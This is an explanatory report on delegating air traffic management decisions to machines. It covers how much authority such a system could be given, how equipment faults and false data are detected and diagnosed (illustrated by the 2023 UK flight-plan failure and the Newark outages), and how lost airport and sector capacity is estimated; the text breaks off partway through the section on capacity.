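# Autonomy in air traffic management: detecting faults, conflicts and lost capacity, and acting within delegated authority

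## What is air traffic management, and what would it mean to delegate authority to a machine?

Air traffic management (ATM) means keeping aircraft apart, matching the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle, and organising the airspace itself. It also includes the radars, radios and computers used for that work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides these services and also regulates aviation. The FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million flights in 2025, its busiest year in more than fifteen years, with 56,676 on the busiest day. About 5,500 aircraft are in the air at peak times, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers*.

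Computers already turn radar returns into tracks, distribute flight plans and warn of aircraft on converging paths, but people make the decisions. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) observed that controllers' procedures had changed little in 50 years. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), written for NASA, found that people still made every final decision about keeping aircraft apart. Delegating authority to a machine would mean letting it make some of those decisions and carry them out, within limits set by a person or organisation that can withdraw the authority.

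### One flight, gate to gate

Before an airline flight from New York to Los Angeles leaves the gate, the pilots listen to a recorded bulletin on the weather and the runway in use. They then call the "clearance delivery" frequency, where a controller gives them their route. This is their first clearance, an authorisation or instruction to follow a route, heading, level or speed. A ground controller directs them to the runway. A tower controller clears them for take-off and, as they climb away, hands them to a departure controller. At least a dozen controllers follow each flight, according to the magazine Business Jet Traveler.

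The departure controller works at a radar display in an approach control facility, which covers the airspace around one or more airports. Farther out, an en route centre takes over. Flying's *Well Structured ATC* describes the system as a layered network in which each type of facility handles one phase of flight. The United States has more than 520 towers, 147 approach facilities and 21 en route centres, according to the FAA's *Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026–2030*.

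Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, blocks that one controller or a small team can handle. In a busy sector, a radar controller watches positions and gives immediate instructions, while a data controller manages flight information and plans further ahead. The flight crosses the continent from sector to sector, changing radio frequency as one controller hands it to the next. Near Los Angeles, approach controllers put it in line for a runway, the tower clears it to land, and a ground controller directs it towards the gates. Airways explains that ramp control can still hold an early arrival until a stand is free.

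Throughout, the pilots fly under instrument flight rules, so they may not change their path without a controller's approval except in an emergency that requires immediate action. Many private pilots instead fly under visual flight rules. In much of the airspace, these rules make pilots responsible for looking out for other aircraft and judging what counts as "well clear".

Flying lists several kinds of surveillance that show the controller where an aircraft is. Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo from the airframe. Secondary radar interrogates a transponder on board, which replies with a code and an altitude. With automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), the aircraft works out its own position, normally from satellite signals, and transmits it to anyone in range. Primary radar therefore still works when an aircraft's electronics have failed, whereas the reliability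 of an ADS-B position depends on the aircraft's equipment.

The controller applies a separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules permit between two aircraft. En route it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a conflict is a predicted breach of it. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the controllers' rulebook, doubles the en route horizontal minimum to 10 miles at and above 60,000 feet. It reduces the minimum to 3 miles close to a suitable radar, and to 2.5 miles on the last 10 miles to certain runways, provided among other things that landing aircraft vacate them within 50 seconds on average. Wake turbulence can increase the minimum, so a light aircraft behind one of the largest airliners may need 8 miles near an airport. A machine that separates traffic therefore needs data on which sensor is feeding the display, which airspace the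 aircraft are in and what types they are. Lacher and colleagues point out that although the minima are precise and providers record every breach, nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains when everyone respects them.

Two other groups of people affect the flight without speaking to its crew. Traffic managers regulate how many flights reach an airport or sector, and when. If thunderstorms reduce the number of landings at Los Angeles, they may hold the aircraft at its gate in New York. They also keep traffic within what controllers can manage, since radio congestion and mental workload limit how many flights a sector can take. When there are too few controllers, the FAA restricts flights to the number its staff can handle safely, as the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) describes. Some facilities are short of controllers. The New York approach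 facility had 112 fully certified controllers in September 2025 against a target of 160, with 71 more in training, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*.

The other group, equipment technicians, installs, monitors, repairs and certifies about 74,000 pieces of equipment in five disciplines: radar, communications, navigational aids, the automation behind controllers' displays, and "environmental" systems such as backup power and cooling. Some of this equipment is based on 1960s designs. Technicians at 29 operations centres watch the systems in their own region, and others monitor the national network around the clock. The FAA is also short of technicians. At 67 facilities it cannot staff every shift, so repairs take longer.

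### Hours, minutes and the last minute

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, divides the task of limiting collision risk into three layers, each with its own time scale.

Strategic conflict management happens from tens of minutes to days ahead. It includes designing the airspace, balancing demand against capacity, and ordering traffic into streams. The delay at the New York gate is an example. At this stage, planners try to leave no more conflicts than controllers can deal with later, rather than remove them all.

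Separation provision is the sector controller's job of finding pairs of aircraft that would otherwise come too close and changing the path of at least one. Controllers usually do this a few minutes to tens of minutes ahead. Collision avoidance begins when separation has broken down. On an airliner, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby transponders and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

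Closing speeds show why the layers cannot replace one another. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute and would cover the 5-mile minimum separation in under 20 seconds. Ten minutes before meeting, they are 160 miles apart, and a slight turn would be enough to keep them separated. But acting that early requires knowing each aircraft's planned path, because a straight-line projection from its current velocity is wrong as soon as it turns or levels off. Controllers have flight plans and the clearances they have issued. The "detect and avoid" equipment developed for drones generally has only current position and velocity, and Lacher and colleagues put its useful range at tens of seconds to a minute or two.

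Most automation of conflict management has gone into the first and last layers, strategic planning and collision avoidance. New planning services let drone operators reserve airspace before take-off, and TCAS and related systems help aircraft avoid collisions. Less has gone into the middle layer, where human controllers separate airliners. ICAO requires everyone to know, before separation begins, who the "separator" is, meaning the agent responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Any handover to a machine would have to meet this condition. ICAO would make the airspace user the separator by default, and assign the role to a separation service only where safety or the design of the system requires one.

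### Four activities inside every function

To describe a machine's role, we need to know what it does as well as which layer it works in. In *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, Idris, Dao and colleagues split every ATM function into four activities: acquiring information, assessing its impact, planning a solution and implementing it. These closely follow the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop from the theory of air combat. The examples below apply the four activities to three kinds of trouble.

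| Activity | A failing radar | A storm near an airport | Two converging aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Read the radar's status reports and compare its tracks with other sensors | Gather forecasts, runway status and schedules | Gather positions, levels, flight plans and winds |
| Assess impact | Work out which sectors lose coverage | Estimate by how much arrivals exceed capacity | Predict the closest approach and compare it with the minimum |
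| Plan a solution | Choose another sensor or wider spacing | Choose which flights to delay or reroute | Choose a turn, a new level or a new speed |
| Implement it | Switch the source and inform controllers | Issue new departure times | Send the clearance |

A machine may do some of these steps and not others. A conflict alert gathers positions and predicts a breach, but doesn't propose a response. A decision-support tool also proposes a turn, but leaves the controller to choose and transmit it. The National Research Council committee imagined a machine that does the "act" step without having planned anything. It would relay controllers' decisions to pilots by voice or by data link, the text-message channel between ground and cockpit. The committee thought this could be particularly useful because controllers spend so much of their time talking.

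Even a single function therefore has no single level of autonomy. Difficulty also varies within each activity. Idris and colleagues grade tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, with four levels that run from skill to rules, knowledge and expertise. Comparing a value with a threshold is rule-based assessment. Deciding what to look at when the weather becomes unusual takes knowledge, and choosing a landing site after every engine has failed takes expertise. A system could perform all four activities on a calm day and still be of little help in a situation its designers didn't foresee.

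### "Increasingly autonomous"

The 2014 committee used the term "increasingly autonomous" for systems that perform more complex tasks with substantially less human intervention, for longer periods and sometimes at a distance. A fully autonomous ATM system would need no human controllers. The committee chose to focus on systems between full autonomy and existing automatic equipment.

The committee compared advanced automation with advanced autonomy on 17 characteristics and rated them alike on six. Both usually assist human decision makers, stand in for human actions, react at computer speed, respond to their surroundings, relieve people of tedious tasks and tolerate missing data. Automation sometimes learns from feedback and sometimes responds differently to identical inputs, while autonomy usually does both. The committee saw a larger difference in unfamiliar situations, which automation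 rarely copes with and autonomy usually does. It also judged that automation rarely replaces a human decision maker, while autonomy potentially could. It said automation completely lacks only two of the traits: behaviour that comes from experience instead of design, and value judgements, by which it meant weighted decisions.

That last rating is hard to apply, because even a conventional program for sharing out delay weighs one airline's cost against another's, though its designers may have fixed every weight in advance. The committee held that no characteristic determines which label a system deserves, and that the difference "may be in the eye of the beholder". Since complex systems under either label raise many of the same technical, operational and policy problems, the committee treated them as points on a continuum from full human control to operation without human interaction.

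People still have a role at the far end of that continuum. A car's airbag fires without human approval, but people decided what it may do and when. The National Research Council committee argued that the human role becomes more important as autonomy grows, because so much then depends on design, testing, deployment and monitoring. It also objected to ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow" a pilot to intervene, because it thought nobody was likely to design an unmanned aircraft that way. It preferred "does not require". This wording also suits ATM, where a system might run for hours without help and still accept a controller's correction.

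Two technical properties distinguish many of the more advanced systems, and the National Academies summary of the same study defines them separately. An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience, so its response to the same inputs varies over time and, ideally, improves. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs whether or not it learns. Both properties make testing harder, because a correct response in a test is weaker evidence that the system will respond correctly later.

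The committee envisioned less autonomy for ATM than for aircraft. In the cockpit, it foresaw systems that intervene when safety requires it, single-pilot airliners, and perhaps passenger aircraft with no pilot. On the ground, it foresaw machines that help controllers and traffic managers do their jobs better by guiding them, monitoring both their performance and the whole system for signs of coming failure, and performing some functions that only people could perform before. Elsewhere it allowed that each pair of controllers might handle more aircraft or, in the extreme, that one of the pair might become unnecessary. The FAA's plans in 2026 were similar. It intended to give controllers electronic flight strips, data link and better decision support, and to use artificial intelligence to simulate traffic well before the day of departure, but none of this transfers a controller's authority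 over aircraft to a machine.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

To explain what such a transfer would involve, we need to distinguish authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Lacher and colleagues use definitions that ASTM, a standards organisation, derived from US aviation regulations. Authority is the power or right to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility is the obligation to complete an assigned task successfully. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what the responsible party did or failed to do. It differs from liability, which is the legal duty to pay for injury or damage and is determined by the courts.

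An autopilot shows how authority, responsibility and accountability can be separated. A pilot who switches it on gives it the authority and responsibility to hold a course, but must keep watching, can take both back at any moment, and remains accountable for the flight. Delegation goes much further in a modern jet engine, where a digital controller governs fuel flow with no manual override, and if it fails, so does the engine. Lacher and colleagues conclude that authority and responsibility may pass to a fully automated system but accountability must stay with people, individually or as an organisation. Deciding which people should be accountable is harder.

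Designers have proposed elaborate scales for the steps between a machine that advises and one that acts independently, but one example shows the most important differences. Suppose two aircraft at the same level are on course to pass 3 miles apart in eight minutes, and a ground system calculates that turning one of them 15 degrees right would keep them far enough apart.

If the system only recommends, it displays the turn but cannot send it. The controller may send it, change it or ignore it. If the controller has a veto, the system displays the same turn and sends it by data link after, say, 30 seconds unless the controller cancels it. If the system acts independently, it sends the turn at once and informs the controller afterwards.

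The machine acquires the information, assesses the impact and plans the solution in the same way each time, but the effect of a controller's silence differs. If the machine only recommends a turn, a controller who is busy with another aircraft stops it by not responding. If the controller can veto the turn, not responding lets it go ahead. If the machine acts independently, it sends the first message whether or not the controller is paying attention. The controller can still issue a new clearance to undo the turn, but by then the pilots may already have begun it.

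## How would the system detect and diagnose failing equipment and false data?

The 15-degree turn in that example depends on accurate position data. If one of the aircraft is 2 miles from where the radar data put it, the system may order an unnecessary turn or miss a pair that is about to breach the separation minimum. So a system with delegated authority has to detect that equipment has failed or data are false, then diagnose the cause well enough to choose a response. A controller whose screen goes blank has detected a fault but not diagnosed it, because the fault could be in the screen, the radar or the line between them.

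### Status signals and backups

Most ATM equipment tests itself and sends regular status reports on its power, temperature, transmitter output and the like. A monitoring computer raises an alarm if a report contains an error code or if the reports stop. This method is fast and inexpensive, but it catches only the faults that designers thought to test for. For example, a radar can pass all its own tests while its antenna is misaligned by a fraction of a degree.

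Engineers also install critical equipment in pairs and check that the second unit is ready to take over. Because a backup sits idle, it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup line breaks once a year on average. If technicians test it monthly, a break goes unnoticed for about half a month on average, so the line has an undetected fault about 4% of the time. Hourly test messages would cut that to about 0.006%, not counting repair time.

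On 21 September 2026 the approach facility in Philadelphia that handles Newark's traffic lost both its lines. A switch on the primary line failed, and staff then discovered that railway construction workers had cut the backup fibre (Funk, 2026, *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights*). Controllers had no radar or communications for hours. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. until after 5:20 p.m. (Funk, 2026, *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems*). Continuous testing would have revealed the cut at once, but how much that would have helped depends on how long the fibre had been cut. Technicians might have repaired it with a day's warning, but in ten minutes they could have done little except tell controllers to slow the traffic.

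### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

Some faults produce data that look normal in isolation. To catch them, a monitor can predict each measurement and subtract the prediction from the sensor's reading to get the residual.

An airliner flying at 480 knots should move 1.6 nautical miles between sweeps of a long-range radar that scans every 12 seconds. If the radar shows that it moved 1.9 miles, the residual, or difference between the measured and expected movement, is 0.3 miles. That residual matters if it is large compared with the normal scatter. If residuals from a healthy radar have a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, this one is three standard deviations out, and noise that follows a bell curve would produce a residual at least that large about once in 370 measurements. A threshold of two standard deviations would give a false alarm about once in 22 measurements, and a threshold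 of five about once in 1.7 million, but the higher threshold would miss more small faults.

The test depends on an accurate prediction. An aircraft that begins a turn produces a large residual even when the radar is working, so the monitor needs the flight plan and the latest clearance to avoid flagging the radar as faulty. Slow faults are harder to detect. A monitor can add up residuals over many sweeps and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, which catches a small error that is always in the same direction. But tracking software corrects its predictions using the radar's measurements, so if the error grows gradually, the predictions drift with it and the residuals stay small. Detecting this kind of fault requires a second source of data.

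### Comparing independent sensors

Radar and ADS-B are useful checks on each other because only ADS-B depends on the aircraft's own navigation. Suppose their positions normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 nautical miles in any given direction, and one aircraft's radar position is 0.2 nautical miles east of its ADS-B position. That gap of two standard deviations is weak evidence of a fault, because with 20 aircraft on the screen and nothing wrong, about one would show an east-west gap at least that large at any moment.

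Now suppose the average gap across all 20 aircraft is 0.2 miles east. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.1 ÷ √20, or about 0.022 miles, and the average is about nine standard errors from zero. Chance would practically never produce an average that large, so the gaps must share a cause.

The calculation depends heavily on the aircraft's normal errors being independent. If they had a correlation of 0.25 with one another, perhaps because the same small timing error affects them all, the standard error would rise to about 0.054 miles and the same gap would be only 3.7 standard errors. This is still suspicious, but adding more aircraft would hardly strengthen the evidence.

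The monitor also has to average errors in angle, rather than eastward errors, to reveal a misaligned antenna. The misalignment shifts aircraft north of the antenna one way and aircraft south of it the other way, so the eastward errors could cancel out even though every position was wrong.

When a radar and ADS-B disagree about an aircraft's position, the system can tell that something is wrong but not which source is at fault. A second radar covering the same aircraft can help identify it. If the second radar agrees with ADS-B, the first radar is probably at fault. If the two radars agree with each other, the system should suspect satellite navigation. If all three disagree, there is more than one fault or a cause that nobody has listed, and the system should not pick one source to trust. The third source must be independent of the other two. A display track that already blends radar with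 ADS-B cannot serve as a check on either, and some ground sensors take their timing from the same satellites that supply the aircraft's position.

### Jamming and spoofing

Signals from navigation satellites are extremely weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so they are easy to disrupt. A jammer overwhelms them with noise on the same frequency, and the receiver then loses its position or reports it with low confidence. Because ADS-B messages include a measure of position quality, ground systems can usually detect a problem.

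A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals instead. The receiver may accept them and calculate a precise but false position, which the aircraft then broadcasts as if it were correct. Airline crews now expect both kinds of interference around conflict zones. Spoofing is more dangerous for an automated separator because the false position goes straight into the conflict calculation, whereas a missing position prompts caution.

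Cross-checks expose crude spoofing quickly. The reported position may jump by tens of miles in a second, giving an enormous residual. Receivers that lock on to the same counterfeit signals can all calculate the same false position, so several aircraft appear on top of one another in the ADS-B data while radar shows them well apart. A careful spoofer could start from the true position and pull the receiver away slowly enough to keep each residual small. Comparison with radar can still reveal this, but only once the gap exceeds the normal scatter. Over the ocean, where radar doesn't reach, a monitor would have to rely on the aircraft's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning without any outside signal.

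NASA has also tried to predict navigation problems before a flight encounters them. In *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*, Young, Ancel and colleagues included two services that forecast GPS quality and another for radio interference. They built these for small drones at low altitude. Forecasts help more with foreseeable signal problems than with a hostile transmitter that someone has just switched on.

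### From symptoms to a cause

A diagnostic program can apply the reasoning about the second radar more generally. It stores a list of possible causes, with the symptoms each should produce and how common each is. It then ranks the causes by how well they explain everything observed. For the disagreement between radar and ADS-B, part of the list might look like this.

| Possible cause | First radar and ADS-B | Second radar and ADS-B | Pattern of the errors |
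|---|---|---|---|
| First radar's antenna is misaligned | Disagree | Agree | Grow with distance, reaching 0.2 miles at 115 miles for an error of 0.1 degrees |
| First radar's clock is wrong | Disagree | Agree | Lie along each aircraft's path, at 0.2 miles for an error of 1.5 seconds at 480 knots |
| Interference with satellite navigation | Disagree | Disagree | Affect aircraft in one region |
| Navigation fault on one aircraft | Disagree for that aircraft | Disagree for that aircraft | Leave other aircraft unaffected |

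Symptoms that appear together are especially useful for diagnosis. If radar and radio fail at the same instant, a fault in a line or power supply that serves both is much more likely than two separate breakdowns. To make this inference, the program needs an accurate map of what connects to what, and such maps are hard to maintain. NATS (En Route) plc, or NERL, the main provider of air traffic services in the United Kingdom, concluded after a system failure in 2023 that its constant upgrades made an up-to-date map of its whole system "effectively impossible".

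A learned anomaly detector does not need a list of causes. Engineers train it on records of normal operation, often by having it compress and reconstruct the data. It learns to reconstruct common patterns well, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual pattern. This error is in effect another residual, with a learned model supplying the prediction. The detector can flag combinations that no engineer wrote a rule for, such as a slight rise in message delays together with a few dropped radar tracks.

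A learned detector flags rare events, which are often harmless. A holiday schedule or an unusual wind could set it off. If the training records include an undetected fault, the detector will treat that fault as normal. It also helps little with diagnosis, because a high score doesn't identify the broken part. It therefore seems better suited to showing technicians where to look than to disconnecting equipment automatically.

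### How many alarms would be real?

Any of these methods can look excellent in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in service. Imagine a monitor that detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of healthy checks. If there is one fault in every 100,000 checks, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

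About 1% of the monitor's alarms would be real. In 10 million checks, it would catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms. At one check a second, technicians would get about 86 false alarms a day from this monitor alone, and they would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

If a second monitor that uses an independent method and performs as well as the first must also raise an alarm, the chance that the fault is real rises to about 91%, while the pair still catches 98% of faults. Repeating the first check is less useful because whatever caused the first error will probably cause it again.

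Some working systems nonetheless treat repeated failures as evidence of a fault. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications, described one for data link in its *Interim Automated Block List Process Overview* (2024). If an aircraft has four consecutive failures of message assurance during an en route session, the system ends the session and puts the aircraft on a block list. If 5% of messages failed at random, all four messages would fail in only one of every 160,000 sequences of four. Real failures cluster where radio coverage is poor, so the true rate of mistaken blocks would be higher. By design, the system can isolate an aircraft from data link, but FAA staff must remove it from the list by hand.

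### The UK flight-plan failure of 2023

In NERL's failure on 28 August 2023, a system detected a problem correctly but responded badly. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed a panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The flight plan was valid. Before it reached NERL, Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, had converted it to a European format and added extra waypoints, which are named positions along a route. To find the part of the route inside UK airspace, NERL's software identified the entry point and then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan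 did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

The software detected that this was impossible. To keep bad data away from controllers, it disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan, failed in the same way and disconnected too, all within about 20 seconds. The primary and backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran identical software on identical hardware. Having a backup therefore protected NERL against a broken component but not against an error in the code.

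| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives, and the primary and backup both stop |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | NERL first contacts a specialist on call at home |
| 11:00 | Restrictions on flights take effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist reaches the site and soon begins full restarts |
| 12:32 | The four-hour store of processed flight data runs out |
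| 12:39 | The software supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, joins a call |
| 12:58 | The supplier directs engineers to isolate the plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting the processing software could not work because a separate message switch kept each plan in a queue until the software acknowledged it. The software stopped before it could acknowledge this plan, so the switch sent it again every time the two reconnected. The switch had no function for setting aside a message after repeated failures. NERL's engineers understood the two systems individually, but finding the cause required the supplier's knowledge of how they interacted. The supplier found it within about half an hour of getting the call.

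The review found no safety incident directly caused by the failure. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

Two units had stopped within seconds of each other, just after receiving the same plan, so independent hardware faults were a very poor explanation. A simple diagnostic program in the message switch could have recorded which message came before each stoppage, moved it to a holding queue after the second, and asked a person to deal with that flight. In principle, this would have taken minutes instead of nearly four and a half hours.

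NERL and its supplier had two reasons for the original design. Later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt what follows. The software also could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were, so stopping was the cautious choice. The panel found neither reason sufficient and maintained that the design should have included something like a quarantine. The panel seems right. The switch could also hold back later amendments to the same flight, and processing the next plan would have tested whether the problem was widespread. If a second, unrelated plan had then failed, stopping everything would have been easier to justify.

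Better testing could also have prevented the failure. NERL had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the supplier overlooked the necessary logic when coding, and neither company caught the omission in its checks. The system had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances arose. A learned detector might have marked the plan as unusual, but it would also have marked many harmless ones.

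### Newark in 2025

In July 2024 the FAA moved responsibility for Newark's airspace from the New York approach facility to Philadelphia. The computer that processed the radar data stayed in New York and sent the data to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines (FAA, 2025).

Within weeks, on 27 August, a technician's mistake left a Philadelphia controller without radar for about 90 seconds, and the controller had to guide half a dozen aircraft from memory, according to Flying's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*. Radar failed again in September, and in November controllers lost all their frequencies, which closed the airspace for nearly an hour. Early in 2025 phantom aircraft appeared on screens during a night shift, the trade publication SupplyChainBrain reported.

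On 28 April 2025 the primary line failed and controllers lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, attributed the failure to a burnt copper wire. Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) quotes an FAA official who told the Senate that the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do". At about 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, both lines failed and the facility again lost radar and communications for about 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 6 miles in that time, twice the usual minimum separation near a suitable radar.

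On 28 April, the simultaneous loss of radar and radio pointed to the shared line almost immediately, but controllers needed a working backup and a fast switch to it to restore the radar picture. The nearest thing to a test of this came on 11 May, two days after the second blackout, when a line failed again and the radar stayed on. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy credited a new software update, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* (2025). This is encouraging for automatic switching, though one success cannot show how the update would handle a different kind of failure. On 19 May, the facility lost its radio frequencies for about two seconds.

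Monitoring over months might have helped more, because a program that counted short outages could have singled out Philadelphia's lines by the autumn of 2024. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found telecommunications outages at the facility rose 28% after the move. The audit did not establish a clear link between the transfer of controllers and the 2025 blackouts. But SupplyChainBrain described a 2023 email in which a controller had already warned a supervisor that communications had become dangerously unreliable, so more alarms would have achieved little unless someone with a budget acted on them.

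By July 2025 the FAA had put a new fibre network into service between New York and Philadelphia, with two separate paths so that equipment would keep working if one failed. The facility's loss of both lines in September 2026 suggests that separate paths still need constant checking.

### What to do after a diagnosis

Once a system has identified a likely cause, it can switch to another source, isolate the faulty part, restart it, enter a degraded mode or alert someone. It would often combine several of these.

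Switching to a healthy alternative suits a clear failure, such as a dead line beside a working one. Isolation suits something that is harming other parts of the system, such as the flight plan in NERL's queue. A restart clears a temporary software error, but if the cause is an input that will arrive again, the system will fail again.

A degraded mode gives up some capacity or functions to stay safe. If approach controllers lose a nearby radar and must rely on a more distant one, they may have to keep aircraft 5 miles apart instead of 3. In NERL's degraded mode, staff typed in flight data by hand and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They gave priority to changes for aircraft already in the air, because controllers were relying on that information. NERL calculated that handling even 80% of the normal load by hand would take about 200 more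 people and introduce too many errors. A degraded mode like this therefore provides time to repair the system and restrict traffic.

The system should alert controllers whenever it responds in any of these ways. Controllers who don't know that equipment has degraded will keep trusting it, as happened before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany.

Acting on a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than the fault itself. Suppose spoofing has shifted the ADS-B positions of 20 aircraft, and a program wrongly diagnoses a radar fault. If it switches the display to ADS-B alone, the controller sees only the false positions for those aircraft and can no longer see that they disagree with the radar.

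The false-alarm calculation gives a rough rule for when to switch. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *B* the harm a switch would prevent and *H* the harm a needless switch would cause, switching makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. With the single monitor above, *p* is about 1%, so a switch would have to prevent about 100 times as much harm as a needless one would cause. If two independent monitors agree, *p* is about 91%, and switching could be worthwhile even if a needless switch would cause several times as much harm as a needed one would prevent. Where the alternative is a blank screen, *H* is close to zero, so the machine might as well try the backup at once.

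The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 shows how large *H* can be. An L3Harris technician was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of an upgrade from copper wire to fibre. A fault in the main fibre line kept the router from accepting its configuration. The technician didn't know about the fault and forced the change through, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, as reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). This caused a cascade on a backup copper line and a flood of signals that shut down the network.

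L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The new router sent thousands of connection attempts and overloaded older parts of the network, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). Radar and communications cut in and out at 17 of the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, at times on both primary and backup lines. Flights stayed on the ground for more than four hours. Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without trouble.

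A person made the change, but an automatic repair program could easily do the same. It might find a router unconfigured, try again, and override the error that was stopping it. Ordinary engineering precautions would limit the damage: the program could test the line before changing anything, make the change in one place first, undo it if conditions got worse, and wait longer after each failed attempt to connect. Longer waits prevent a flood of messages, since a device that doubles its waiting time after every failure soon sends very few. Which of these repairs a machine should make without asking depends on its authority as well as its accuracy.

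### In-time safety management

Aviation has traditionally found many of its hazards by studying records after flights have landed. NASA and the National Academies have worked on a much faster approach, the in-time aviation safety management system, which would monitor flights and equipment for rising risk during operations, assess that risk, and mitigate it before an accident.

The National Academies' *Mitigation and Implementation* illustrated the idea with Asiana Airlines flight 214, which struck a sea wall at San Francisco in 2013. The airline required a stable approach by 500 feet, but the crew continued without one and began to climb away only at 100 feet, which was too late. An in-time system could have detected the unstable approach at 500 feet and, depending on its authority, advised the crew to climb or started the climb itself.

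Young and colleagues tested parts of such a system on drones weighing less than 55 pounds at NASA's Langley Research Center. They were investigating more than 20 services, functions and capabilities, including battery predictions, diagnostic programs that look for anomalies, and software that selects and carries out an emergency plan. One onboard program combined readings from the aircraft in a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of an abnormal condition, and then estimated the risk to people below. Each estimate took about 50 milliseconds with a simple model of the drone's motion and 500 to 700 milliseconds with a more detailed one. New data on the aircraft's state arrived every half-second to two seconds, so the program could roughly keep up.

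The tests also showed that bad data can disrupt a monitor. The battery model could become unstable when it received negative, zero or very large values for electric current, and the researchers had to add a constraint as a work-around. A monitor for ATM would need the same protection, because faulty equipment would send it strange values.

These results come from much simpler systems than an air traffic facility. The drones' missions lasted no more than 20 minutes, and each program monitored one small aircraft with a known design. A facility depends on old and new equipment from many suppliers, with connections that its engineers may not fully understand. The National Academies committee expected the actions of in-time systems to create some new risks, because nobody can foresee every interaction in such a complex network. It also doubted that existing techniques could respond to many risks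 in the short time available. Anomalies can spread across aircraft and operations so fast that their root cause becomes hard to find, so a system may have to contain the damage before it can diagnose the fault.

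## How would it recognise lost capacity and decide which flights to delay or reroute?

When a fault or a storm reduces the number of aircraft an airport can land, flights already heading there keep coming. Traffic managers, or an automated system in their place, have to predict how many aircraft won't be able to land on time and decide where those aircraft should wait. They often have hours to act, but they depend on forecasts that may be wrong.

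### What sets capacity

A runway used only for landings takes one aircraft at a time, so its capacity is the ground speed of arriving aircraft divided by the distance between them. At 140 knots and an average spacing of 3.5 nautical miles, 40 aircraft land each hour. That spacing might be a 3-mile separation minimum plus a half-mile margin that controllers add so that ordinary variation doesn't cause a breach.

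A 35-knot headwind slows the same aircraft to 105 knots over the ground. If controllers keep the same spacing, only 30 land each hour, even though no equipment has failed. Without the headwind, a radar fault that raises the minimum to 5 miles cuts the rate to about 25 if controllers keep their half-mile margin. The rate also falls because heavy aircraft need more room behind them, wet runways take longer to vacate, and departures take up runway time. At airports with two parallel runways close together, low cloud can cut capacity by almost half, because pilots may land side by side only while they can see each other.

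A sector's capacity depends mostly on how much work its controller can handle. Suppose each aircraft takes 40 seconds of the controller's time, and the controller can be busy for 70% of each hour, with the rest kept in reserve for surprises. The sector can then take 63 aircraft an hour. If each stays for 10 minutes, about 10 or 11 are present at once. When thunderstorms make pilots ask for detours, each aircraft might take 60 seconds, and capacity drops to 42 an hour. Losing data link has a similar effect, because the controller must give every clearance by voice.

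This simple model overestimates capacity at high traffic levels because the work of watching for conflicts grows faster than the traffic. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could come into conflict, and 15 aircraft form 105.

### Detecting a loss and forecasting the next one

The most direct way to detect lost capacity is to count landings, but a low count may only reflect low demand. If only 30 aircraft arrived in the past hour, 30 landings don't indicate lost capacity. The count measures capacity only when aircraft are queuing to land.

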